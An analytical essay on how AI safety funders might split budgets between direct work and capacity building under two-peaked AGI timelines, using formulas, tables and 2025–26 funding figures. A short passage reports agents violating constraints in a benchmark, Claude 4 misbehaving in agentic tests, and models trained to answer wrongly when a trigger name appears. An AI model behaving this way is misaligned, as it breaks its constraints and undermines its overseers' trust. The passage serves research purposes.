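Leverage can change the plan a little or completely, depending on the returns curve. The table gives the share of a sole funder's budget that should go to direct work, with *p* = 0.5, *G* = 4 and illustrative values of ℓ.

| Leverage ratio ℓ, soon to late | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 33% | 59% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 67% |
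| 1.5 | 36% | 60% | 71% |
| 3 | 69% | 75% | 78% |
| 10 | 96% | 91% | 86% |

With logarithmic returns (γ = 1), Taylor's 1.5-fold advantage moves ten percentage points of the budget to direct safety work. Even a tenfold advantage leaves 9% for capacity building. The faster returns diminish, the less the advantage matters, because extra money for the favoured scenario soon achieves little.

For a small funder with nearly constant returns, the same ratio can change where the whole budget goes. Suppose the funder has allowed for probability, neglect and growth, and finds that capacity building does 20% more good per dollar than direct work. Taylor's numbers imply that the soon future is worth 1.3 or 1.5 times as much as the late one, which would move all $10 million to direct work, while MacAskill's numbers would keep it all in capacity building. Taylor and MacAskill wrote the same note, but they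 would be giving opposite advice based on guesses they might change the next day. When the two options are this close, the funder would do better to compare the teams applying for money.

### What happens to the valley

Taylor and MacAskill's most valuable future falls in the 2030s, between the two peaks in the funder's timeline. A funder who ignores that decade because AI is unlikely to arrive then might be neglecting the years when success would be worth most.

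This makes little difference if the valley between the two peaks is deep. Suppose the funder assigns a 45% probability to the soon scenario, 10% to a middle one around 2035 and 45% to the late one, and uses the note's 2045 values for the late one. With logarithmic returns and equally effective work at every date, the middle scenario should get about 15% of the budget instead of 10%. A small funder should put everything into the middle scenario only if work on it had 4.5 times the leverage of work on the others, which is far more than either author's estimates support.

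If the valley between the two peaks is shallow, the middle period can count for most. The 80,000 Hours forecast gives a 40% chance that AI comes in the next few years and a 30% chance that it comes later but before 2036. Multiplying each probability by the value of that future makes the middle period count for 4% less than the early one on Taylor's numbers and 16% more on MacAskill's. A small funder with this forecast could reasonably put its whole budget into work that produces results by the early 2030s, such as short training programmes that leave new researchers several years to work.

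The middle period could lose its advantage if AI safety is less neglected then. One answer to Kokotajlo's question in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* suggested that AI safety would be most neglected if AI came very soon or very late. In between, AI would be a bigger concern and the safety field would have grown. After a long slump, people might have stopped thinking about AI and lost trust in those who had warned about it. If that happened in the funder's late scenario, few people would still be working on safety, and each one the funder had helped to train and keep in the field would matter more than in the growth models.

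## How much work keeps its value after a change of methods

Direct work done now has some value even if AI comes late, though the case for splitting a budget has so far assumed it has none. Researchers who test today's models learn skills they can use on other kinds of AI, and some of their methods may still work on them. The transfer rate τ is how much a dollar of direct work done now helps in the late scenario, as a fraction of how much a dollar of capacity building helps. If τ is 0.3, $10 million of direct work helps as much in the late scenario as $3 million of capacity building.

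### How transfer changes the split

If a funder puts a share *x* of the budget into direct work, the late scenario gets *G*(1 − *x*) units of effort from capacity building and another τ*Gx* from the direct work. The funder should therefore maximise

$V(x) = p\,f(x) + (1-p)\,f\big(G\,[1-(1-\tau)x]\big)$

With logarithmic returns and nobody else spending, the derivative is zero when

$\dfrac{p}{x} = \dfrac{(1-p)(1-\tau)}{1-(1-\tau)x}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x = \dfrac{p}{1-\tau}$

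If the formula gives more than 1, the whole budget should go to direct work. At even odds, a τ of 0.3 raises direct work's share from 50% to 71%, and a τ of 0.5 raises it to 100%.

A sole funder with logarithmic returns always splits the budget when there is no transfer. Transfer makes the first dollar of capacity building worth much less, because direct work already provides something for the late scenario. The same happens with other returns curves. If *G* is 4 and the odds are even, direct work should take the whole budget once τ reaches about 0.61 with square-root returns (γ = 0.5), or 0.39 with γ = 2.

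Overestimating τ is a worse mistake than underestimating it. Suppose the true value is 0.05 but the funder believes it is 0.5 and spends everything on direct work. With logarithmic returns and even odds, this is as bad as losing 56% of the budget. The opposite mistake, believing τ is 0.05 when it is 0.5, is as bad as losing 12%. A funder who is unsure about τ should therefore put some money into capacity building.

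With constant returns, direct work is the better choice if

$p > (1-p)\,G\,(1-\tau)$

If *G* is 4, the required *p* is 0.80 with no transfer, 0.67 when τ is 0.5, and 0.44 when τ is 0.8.

If a small funder has estimated the value of a unit of direct work relative to a unit of capacity building, assuming no transfer, it can account for transfer by adding τ to that ratio. With even odds, three times as many total resources in the late scenario and a *G* of 4, the ratio was 0.75, which favoured capacity building. Any τ above 0.25 raises the ratio above 1, which favours direct work.

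### Capacity building that helps early

Quick capacity building, such as a short course, can also help in the soon scenario. Let σ be the share of direct work's value in the soon scenario that a unit of capacity building also provides. The best split with logarithmic returns is then

$x = \dfrac{p}{1-\tau} - \dfrac{(1-p)\,\sigma}{1-\sigma}$

with anything below 0 or above 1 rounded to the nearest limit. The table gives direct work's share of the budget at even odds.

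| Transfer rate τ | σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 43% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 71% | 59% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 88% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the odds are even and the two kinds of work transfer equally well, the best split is 50% again. A high τ therefore favours direct work only if σ is lower. For the small funder whose ratio was 0.75, a σ of 0.2 raises the minimum τ for favouring direct work from 0.25 to 0.40.

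The value of σ depends mostly on how long the training takes. It is close to zero for a doctoral programme if AI arrives within five years, but it could be substantial for a three-month fellowship. A funder could therefore be right to choose a research team over a doctoral programme and a fellowship over the same research team.

### Where the transfer comes from

Direct work can help in the late scenario because its results are still useful, or because it made the field larger. Suppose a share *s* of the results is still useful, and each dollar of direct work builds capacity *c* times as well as a dollar spent on capacity building. Then

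$\tau = c + \dfrac{s}{G}$

The results are divided by *G* because they don't multiply while they wait, whereas people and organisations can.

Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. With a *G* of 4, the research that stays useful would by itself give a τ between 0.0025 and 0.075. Even a τ of 0.075 raises direct work's share only from 50% to 54%.

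In their model, they assumed that research loses 3% of its value a year, which leaves 43% after 28 years. That is above the top of their own range, partly because they converted the range to yearly rates as if 2050 were 38 years away instead of 28. The range actually implies a loss of about 4% to 16% a year. The 3% also covers research that isn't about language models, which may last longer. But *s* would have to be far higher than any of these figures to make much difference. Even if every result stayed useful, τ would be only 0.25.

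A high τ must therefore come mainly from *c*. Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage points out that direct work aimed at short timelines builds a research community, which could turn to other problems if AI takes longer. For example, if a research team trains new researchers 20% as well per dollar as a training programme, and 10% of its results last, τ is about 0.23. A sole funder should then put 65% into direct work, or 52% if σ is 0.2.

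The next table sorts the products of direct work by what a new paradigm would probably leave of them. These are judgements, not measurements.

| Product | What would be left | Can it grow in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|
| Findings about particular language models | Very little | No |
| General methods | The idea, after a good deal of adaptation | Somewhat, if others build on it |
| Trained people | Most of their skills, if they stay in the field | Yes, by training others |
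| Institutions | Staff, money and experience | Yes |
| Laws | General powers, but perhaps not technical definitions | Sometimes, by setting a precedent |
| Reputation | A good name, unless warnings have come to look foolish | Yes, but it can also shrink |

The field also loses researchers over time. If 3% leave each year, as Dickens assumed in one version of his model, 40% will remain after thirty years. Unlike research findings, though, researchers may have trained their replacements before they leave.

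Whether a law stays useful after a change of methods depends on its wording. If it covers only models trained with a very large amount of compute, it might not cover a new kind of AI that needs much less. But a law that lets a regulator inspect any dangerous AI system would still apply, and the regulator would have decades of practice.

Personal influence over AI companies fades much faster, because today's companies may fall behind and new ones will appear. With Cook and Corlouer's half-life of 2.8 years, less than 0.1% of that influence would be left after thirty years. A project that relies on personal contacts at a leading company may be excellent in the soon scenario but worthless in the late one.

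### What has carried over so far

The best evidence on whether methods keep their value comes from mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain what a model does by studying its internal computations. They developed most of their current tools on transformers and have since tried them on other designs.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three of these tools on Mamba and RWKV, recurrent language models that carry forward a compressed summary of the text instead of looking back over all of it. One tool, steering, adds a pattern to a model's internal activity to make some behaviour more or less likely. In Mamba it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. The second tool extracts the model's next-word prediction at each layer as it forms, and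 it worked much as it does in transformers.

The third test is the most relevant to safety. The researchers trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, using only prompts that mentioned "Alice". As in a transformer, the classifiers could still pick out the right answers when "Bob" appeared, even on harder questions.

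These results are encouraging, but the change of design was mild. Recurrent language models still learn by predicting the next word, from much the same text. Diffusion language models differ more, because they write many words at once and refine them in several passes. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, interpretability researchers often judge what a model is doing by the next word it predicts, so their techniques don't directly apply to diffusion models.

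Some of the ideas have carried over anyway. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, to diffusion language models. It found interpretable features there too, and steering with them often worked better than in ordinary language models. But the autoencoders also behaved differently. Inserting one normally makes a model's predictions worse, but in the early layers of a diffusion model it could improve them.

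Safety training may need a similar adjustment. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, found that the middle of a diffusion model's response matters more for safety than the beginning. Their new training method, which targets the middle, resisted attacks better than the alternatives they tested. Training a model to refuse still worked, but researchers had to work out which part of the response to target.

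A new design can also make the results of existing methods harder to interpret, even when it is only a variant of the old one. Many current transformers contain groups of smaller networks called experts and use only a few of them for each input. Researchers often test what a part of a model does by changing its activity and watching the output. In these models, that change can also affect which experts the later layers use, and Barez and colleagues warn that this effect is hard to separate from the direct effect of the change.

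Over longer periods, ideas have sometimes lasted well. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders back to work on sparse coding from 1996, which is about as far in the past as the funder's late scenario is in the future. The study of circuits (small groups of connected features that carry out a task) began with networks that recognise images and later moved to language models. But these are the successes that people remember. Probably very little of what researchers learned about particular networks in the 1990s helps with AI safety now, and few people in 1996 could have predicted which ideas would.

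*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still treated it as an open question whether conclusions about one family of models hold for another. Safety can change even from one model to its successor. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model misbehaved less often in five pairs and more often in four. The rate of misbehavior rose by about 23 percentage points for Grok and 15 for GPT. The comparison doesn't show whether the companies' safety methods stopped working or were changed, but a good test result for one model was a poor predictor of the next model's result.

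Safety training can fall short when the same kind of model is put to a new use. When Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 misbehaved in tests where it acted as an agent, it mainly blamed gaps in the model's safety training. Nearly all of the relevant data came from ordinary chats without tool use, which had been enough when people mostly used models for chat but wasn't enough for agents.

More general training may transfer to a wider range of settings. In another experiment, Anthropic trained models first on a document describing the values they should have, then on simple conversations. Two models trained on identical conversations but different documents learned different values. When models had first been trained on a document, the simple conversations also improved their behaviour in complex tasks where they acted as agents.

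*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents kept the benefits of safety training when researchers later trained them to be more helpful. Most earlier studies had found that further training made models less safe. The paper used a broader notion of safety than refusing harmful requests, so its results may not be directly comparable with those of the earlier studies.

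In most of these cases, people could reuse an idea after some further work, but could not assume that a particular result or set of training data would carry over. The recent examples all involve language models, so they are probably too optimistic a guide to the late scenario, in which the new AI may not be a language model.

### If the next paradigm is very different

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn somewhat like the brain, expects little of today's alignment work to transfer. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that some failures that language models avoid will return in the next paradigm. Programmers would have to write what they want as a reward function in code instead of explaining it in ordinary language. The AI in this paradigm would also keep learning on its own after training, which would create further problems. The summary of his *New version of "Intro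 to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* says that recent progress in AI doesn't resolve these risks.

If he is right, the findings of the funder's research team would have an *s* near the bottom of Cook and Corlouer's range. But safe and capable language models might help researchers train the new AI, test it and watch for dangerous behaviour. The work that made those models trustworthy would then be valuable even if none of its methods applied to the new AI.

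Byrnes doubts this too, because he thinks using AI to supervise AI is unlikely to help in the next paradigm. I find the indirect route more plausible than direct reuse, because language models could help with safety research long before anyone has to supervise the new AI. But AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make language models reliable over the next thirty years, so much of this benefit might come without the funder's money.

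### Whether transfer works better in one direction

Greenblatt expects most work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, and to do little harm there. He thinks work aimed at long timelines usually transfers less well to short ones. In the funder's terms, τ is high and σ is low. If τ is 0.5 and σ is 0.1, a sole funder who thinks short and long timelines equally likely should put 94% of its budget into direct work.

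Greenblatt is probably right about σ for slow projects, because they won't be finished in time. His claim about τ needs more support. Even if most results of direct work remain useful, it can be a poor substitute for capacity building, which has thirty years to multiply. Assuming a *G* of 4 and results that remain fully useful, his view implies a τ of 0.5 only if direct work also builds the field at least a quarter as well as capacity building does.

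That may be true of some projects. A team that hires junior researchers, publishes its methods and attracts students could reach a quarter, but a team that works secretly inside a company and writes tests for its next model probably couldn't. Forethought's note cites detailed plans that use current techniques as an example of work that is most valuable on short timelines.

Direct work can also make the late scenario worse. One reader replied to Greenblatt that AI companies use the possibility of early AI to justify joining the race, and then push the technology forward. If a project mainly speeds up AI, or damages the field's reputation when AI doesn't arrive early, τ could be negative. A τ of −0.25 would lower direct work's share from 50% to 40%.

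### Projects that take decades

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT (2023) argues against spending everything on direct work now and leaving slow projects until AI has failed to arrive, which a funder might do if direct work transfers well. TsviBT thinks AGI needs several major ideas that people must discover in sequence, and gave it only a 3–10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years. The argument for decades-long plans does not depend on that estimate, which is far below most forecasts in late 2026.

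Suppose everyone correctly believes that AI will probably arrive within ten years. Each funder ranks projects by value and pays for the top few. Every list starts with projects that help within ten years, so a project that helps only after thirty gets no funding. Together, the funders put too much into fast projects and too little into slow ones, even though each is acting on a correct belief.

If returns are logarithmic, the best use of the next dollar depends on both how likely each scenario is and how much effort it already receives. A late scenario with a 10% chance is the better choice if it receives less than a ninth as much effort as the early one.

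TsviBT also describes how the shortage can sustain itself. People don't propose slow projects because they expect no funding, and funders see no good slow projects to support. One of TsviBT's examples is research on enhancing human intelligence. If alignment is too hard for people today but not for more intelligent people, having such people a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year.

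It is less clear how neglected slow work is in general. Coefficient Giving spends heavily on capacity building, but much of that work, such as courses and fellowships, is fairly quick, so there could still be a shortage of projects that need twenty years.

Forethought agrees in its note that postponing all such work would have a downside. One example is building an AI safety community in China, which will probably take a long time and matters more if China has caught up by the time AI arrives. Another is supporting candidates for junior political offices, who may reach more powerful positions later.

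The harm from a delay depends on how long the project takes. Suppose AI in the late scenario is equally likely to arrive at any time between 25 and 35 years from now. A 25-year project will certainly be ready if it starts today, but if the funder waits five years to see whether AI comes soon, the chance falls to 50%. A ten-year project will be ready either way and loses only the growth it would have had during the delay. A funder who wants to concentrate on direct work for five years should therefore postpone the ten-year project and start the 25-year one now.

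## Individual choices and the mix across the whole field

Few people could both test this year's AI models and run a 25-year project. Few need to, because the field can split its effort between direct work and capacity building even if nearly everyone in it does only one of them.

### Two people with different strengths

Suppose an experienced researcher can produce ten units of direct work in a year, or six units of later effort by training other people. A student can produce one unit of direct work, or five units of later effort by studying for a doctorate. The researcher is better at both, but gives up about 1.7 units of direct work for each unit of later effort, while the student gives up 0.2. The researcher therefore has a comparative advantage in direct work, and the student has one in capacity building.

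| Plan for the year (illustration) | Direct work | Later effort |
|---|---|---|
| Both divide their time equally | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Researcher does direct work, student studies | 10 | 5 |
| As above, but the researcher teaches for one month | 9.2 | 5.5 |

With logarithmic returns and even odds, the last plan is the best available. If both people divide their time equally instead, they produce the same amount of later effort but 40% less direct work. That is as bad as losing about 23% of everything they produce.

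The real loss could be larger, because half the time often produces less than half the result. A student who spends half of each week on something else might take eight years to finish a four-year doctorate. Some jobs are exceptions. For example, an academic's students may also help with the research.

If output is proportional to time, the same reasoning works for any number of people. Those who give up the least later effort for each unit of direct work should do direct work, those who give up the most should build capacity, and at most one person in between should do both. If the soon scenario becomes less likely, the dividing line between the two groups moves, and only the people close to it should change jobs.

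People may choose by their own forecasts instead. Suppose the student expects AI soon and leaves the doctorate for direct work, while the researcher expects it late and switches to teaching. Together they produce one unit of direct work and six of later effort. If they swapped roles, they would produce ten and five. With logarithmic returns, the researcher should prefer the swap even if the researcher sees only a 10% chance that AI comes soon, because the swap multiplies direct work by ten and reduces later effort by only a sixth.

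Benjamin Todd gives similar career advice in an interview with Qureshi (2026). Todd's scenarios run from AGI by 2029 to a plateau that lasts decades, and he doesn't think everyone needs to bet on the earliest. A new graduate and a senior government official can achieve very different things in the next two years.

### When everyone sees the same shortage

People near the dividing line also need to know how many others are already on each side. Suppose 1,000 people work in the field, all equally good at both kinds of work, and the two scenarios are equally likely. With logarithmic returns, 500 people should do each. If 300 now do direct work and 700 build capacity, one more person would do about 2.3 times as much good in direct work.

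All 700 people building capacity can make this calculation, and each is right that moving to direct work would help if the others stayed put. But only 200 should move. If 650 do, the field ends up with 950 people in direct work and 50 building capacity. That imbalance is as bad as losing 56% of the field, compared with 8% for the original one.

The problem disappears if people move one at a time and check the numbers before each move. If they had to decide all at once without talking, each could move with a probability of two in seven, which would bring the field close to an even split. Neither method works well when the numbers are out of date. For example, someone who starts a doctorate because of a shortage today will finish in about five years, at the same time as everyone else who started one for that reason.

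A large funder can coordinate more easily, because it sees many people's plans and can change what it pays for. Its teams can also specialise. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), one of its AI teams, set up in 2025, plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across possible dates.

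### Ord's advice on the mix

In his essay for Forethought, Ord recommends devoting somewhat more effort to scenarios where AI arrives early than their probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for them. He strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more of this.

He also wants the field to keep projects that need five or more years. He told Wiblin to imagine a town near a volcano. Some experts expect it to erupt within a year, and others don't expect an eruption for ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it makes only that plan and the eruption comes ten years later, it will have wasted the time it had for building.

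Ord has seen some slow projects work during his career. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. Many people working on the largest risks have since told him it inspired them. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. But these examples come from a period in which transformative AI did not arrive, so they are better evidence of what slow projects can achieve than of whether there will be time for another.

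Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises Ord's preferred solution as specialisation across a portfolio, in which somebody should be preparing for each plausible date but individuals needn't hedge. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior post over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. Ord thinks it is a mistake to treat one date as certain and let everyone else make the same bet.

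### The book at shorter odds

A project keeps a share of its value equal to the chance that AI has not yet arrived when the project takes effect. On Ord's forecast, a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its value. Many 2026 forecasts imply a smaller share. To be the better choice, a slow project's value before this discount must exceed the quick alternative's value divided by that share.

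| Forecast | Chance that AI comes first | Value kept | How good the slow project must be, compared with a quick one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, within five years | 20% | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 80,000 Hours, by the end of 2031 | 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| Kokotajlo in early 2026, by January 2033 | 63% | 37% | 2.7 times |
| Top of Lifland and colleagues' range, before 2028 | 65% | 35% | 2.9 times |

The 80,000 Hours figure assumes its 30% for 2030 to 2035 is spread evenly. Kokotajlo's is the sum of the chances Forethought reports for the current presidential term (28%) and the next (35%). The last two rows concern AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which could come somewhat before AI that is transformative in Ord's sense. The last row also stops at 2028, so it suits someone who thinks AI will take decades if it hasn't arrived by then. Anyone who expects more risk in the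 following years should discount the book further.

So Ord's 80% depends heavily on his own forecast, and someone with a *p* of 0.65 should give up many books that Ord would write. The best slow projects could still be worth doing. Ord argues in Wiblin that losing 20% or even 50% matters little if a project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. A project with ten times the impact of the quick alternative is the better choice unless the chance of AI coming first exceeds 90%.

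The table leaves out neglect. Ord thinks neglect sometimes raises the value of direct work done now by more than the risk of finishing too late lowers the value of a slow project. If neglect doubles the value of the quick project, every figure in the last column doubles.

Ord's guess that a slow best option stays best about half the time also depends on his forecast. To estimate roughly how it changes with other forecasts, suppose the chance that a person's best option is at least *r* times as good as the second best is 1/*r*, so that it is at least twice as good half the time. If the best option is slow and the second best is quick, the probability that the slow one stays best equals the share of its value that it keeps. For Ord's guess of one half to hold, neglect and other factors must reduce a five-year project from 80% of its value to 50%. If these factors have the same proportional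 effect for other people, the slow option stays best about 31% of the time for a funder with a *p* of 0.5, and 22% of the time with a *p* of 0.65.

Believing in two dates also changes which slow projects are worth starting. On Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038, a project loses more value the longer it takes, and a twelve-year project keeps only half. On the funder's forecast, a five-year project and a twenty-year project both keep half their value, because AI is very unlikely to arrive after the first would finish but before the second would. The twenty-year project has less time to do good before the late date, but a funder who accepts the book has no other timing-related reason to reject it.

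### Whether the field is already betting on early AI

Ord suspects that the field is betting on early AI, and he sees many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. But he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is doing, and appeals are weak evidence of how people spend their time.

Michael Dickens, who wrote the 2021 model of giving now or later, disagreed in a reply to the essay. Dickens accepts that forecasts should be broad but thinks the field hedges too little against early AI, because it puts too much effort into solving alignment and not enough into slowing AI down. The sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time.

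The reply extends an argument from Dickens (2025), *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, which listed problems that would remain even if someone solved alignment, including misuse, permanent mass unemployment and the welfare of AI systems. Research agendas on these problems usually call for more research. Dickens objects that this works only if AI comes late, and has seen almost no research on how to solve the problems if it comes early. The best answer Dickens knows of in that case is to pause AI.

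Ord and Dickens could both be right, because they mean different things by hedging. Ord asks how much of the field's work is aimed at early dates, while Dickens asks whether that work would succeed if AI came early. A field could put 80% of its effort into preparing for early AI and still be badly prepared for it, if most of the research needed more time than it had. The two also agree more than the exchange suggests, since Ord himself favours a moratorium on superintelligence and an agreement between the United States and China.

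Most direct work raises the chance of success if AI comes soon, but direct work to slow AI down makes it less likely to come soon. Suppose the chance of success is 60% in the soon scenario and 90% in the late one, and the two scenarios are equally likely. A policy that moves ten percentage points of probability from soon to late raises the overall chance of success by three points. Safety research would have to raise the chance of success in the soon scenario by six points to achieve the same gain.

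A government-imposed delay would also leave the field in a better position than the late scenario does, because the AI that eventually arrives could still use today's methods and researchers would have longer to finish their work. But this depends on the delay being achievable, and Dickens acknowledges doubts about that. Ord warns that a moratorium could lead to a backlash or let computing power accumulate while it lasts.

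### What the money and staff figures show

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders. Its estimates add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are approximate because some funders give to one another, two have no figure for 2025, and several of the 2026 numbers are targets.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
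| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical safety, security, policy and field building |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Model safety, defence against biological and cyber threats, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Projects it recommends to large donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly reducing existential risk from AI |
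| BlueDot Impact | None | $11 million | Career changes and small new projects |

None of these totals separates direct work from capacity building, but a rough estimate is possible for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. It committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field building in 2025. Its capacity-building team gave over $150 million that year, which would be about 43% of the total, or 37% of Manifund's higher figure. The true share is probably lower, because the team also funds work on other catastrophic risks.

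*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of the field's history up to June 2026, gives a similar share over a longer period. Field building accounts for $326 million of the roughly $764 million in itemised grants, or 43%. However, the category includes large government programmes such as the one behind Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests current models. If all $159 million of the institute's money is in that category, removing it leaves field building with 28% of the remaining total.

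So capacity building was clearly not short of money in 2025. We have less evidence about 2026, when Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion. It has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Together, those two grants are about 1.5 times what the capacity-building team gave in 2025, which suggests a move towards direct work.

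But the label is doubtful even for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research and could also train people for decades. The same problem affects many smaller grants. FAR.AI, a research organisation, received commitments of over $30 million in 2025 for both research and field building, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The total doesn't show how much went to each.

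Grant totals also leave out what AI companies and universities spend from their own budgets. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, although the dataset counts 657 papers on it from 2025. Employers must be funding most of that research themselves, and much of it is direct safety work.

Staff numbers are also hard to divide between direct safety work and capacity building. The 2025 count of 1,100 full-time workers in the field included about 600 in technical work and 500 in everything else. It lists MATS, which trains researchers, as a technical organisation and omits BlueDot and 80,000 Hours. An academic pointed out that the count misses safety researchers at organisations without "AI safety" in their descriptions, and a member of one listed institute thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics.

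The figures offer some support for Dickens. Pause AI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, had about 20 of the 1,100 staff. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities. Even if all $64 million of the fund's giving went to slowing AI, it would be less than 4% of the 2026 total. Other funders pay for some policy work with the same aim, so the real share is unknown, but it would have to be many times that 4% to rival technical research.

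Ord's suspicion is harder to check because it concerns how long projects take. Much of the capacity building that funders describe is quick. Manifund reports that BlueDot has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million and decides on the smaller ones in an average of five days. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowships while it reassesses them. But the German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund that supports people at any career stage. Coefficient Giving says most of its AI work would be worth doing even if AI came late.

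Funders could settle much of this dispute by publishing the year they expect each grant to start having an effect. Students and researchers near the dividing line would then know more about what the field lacks.
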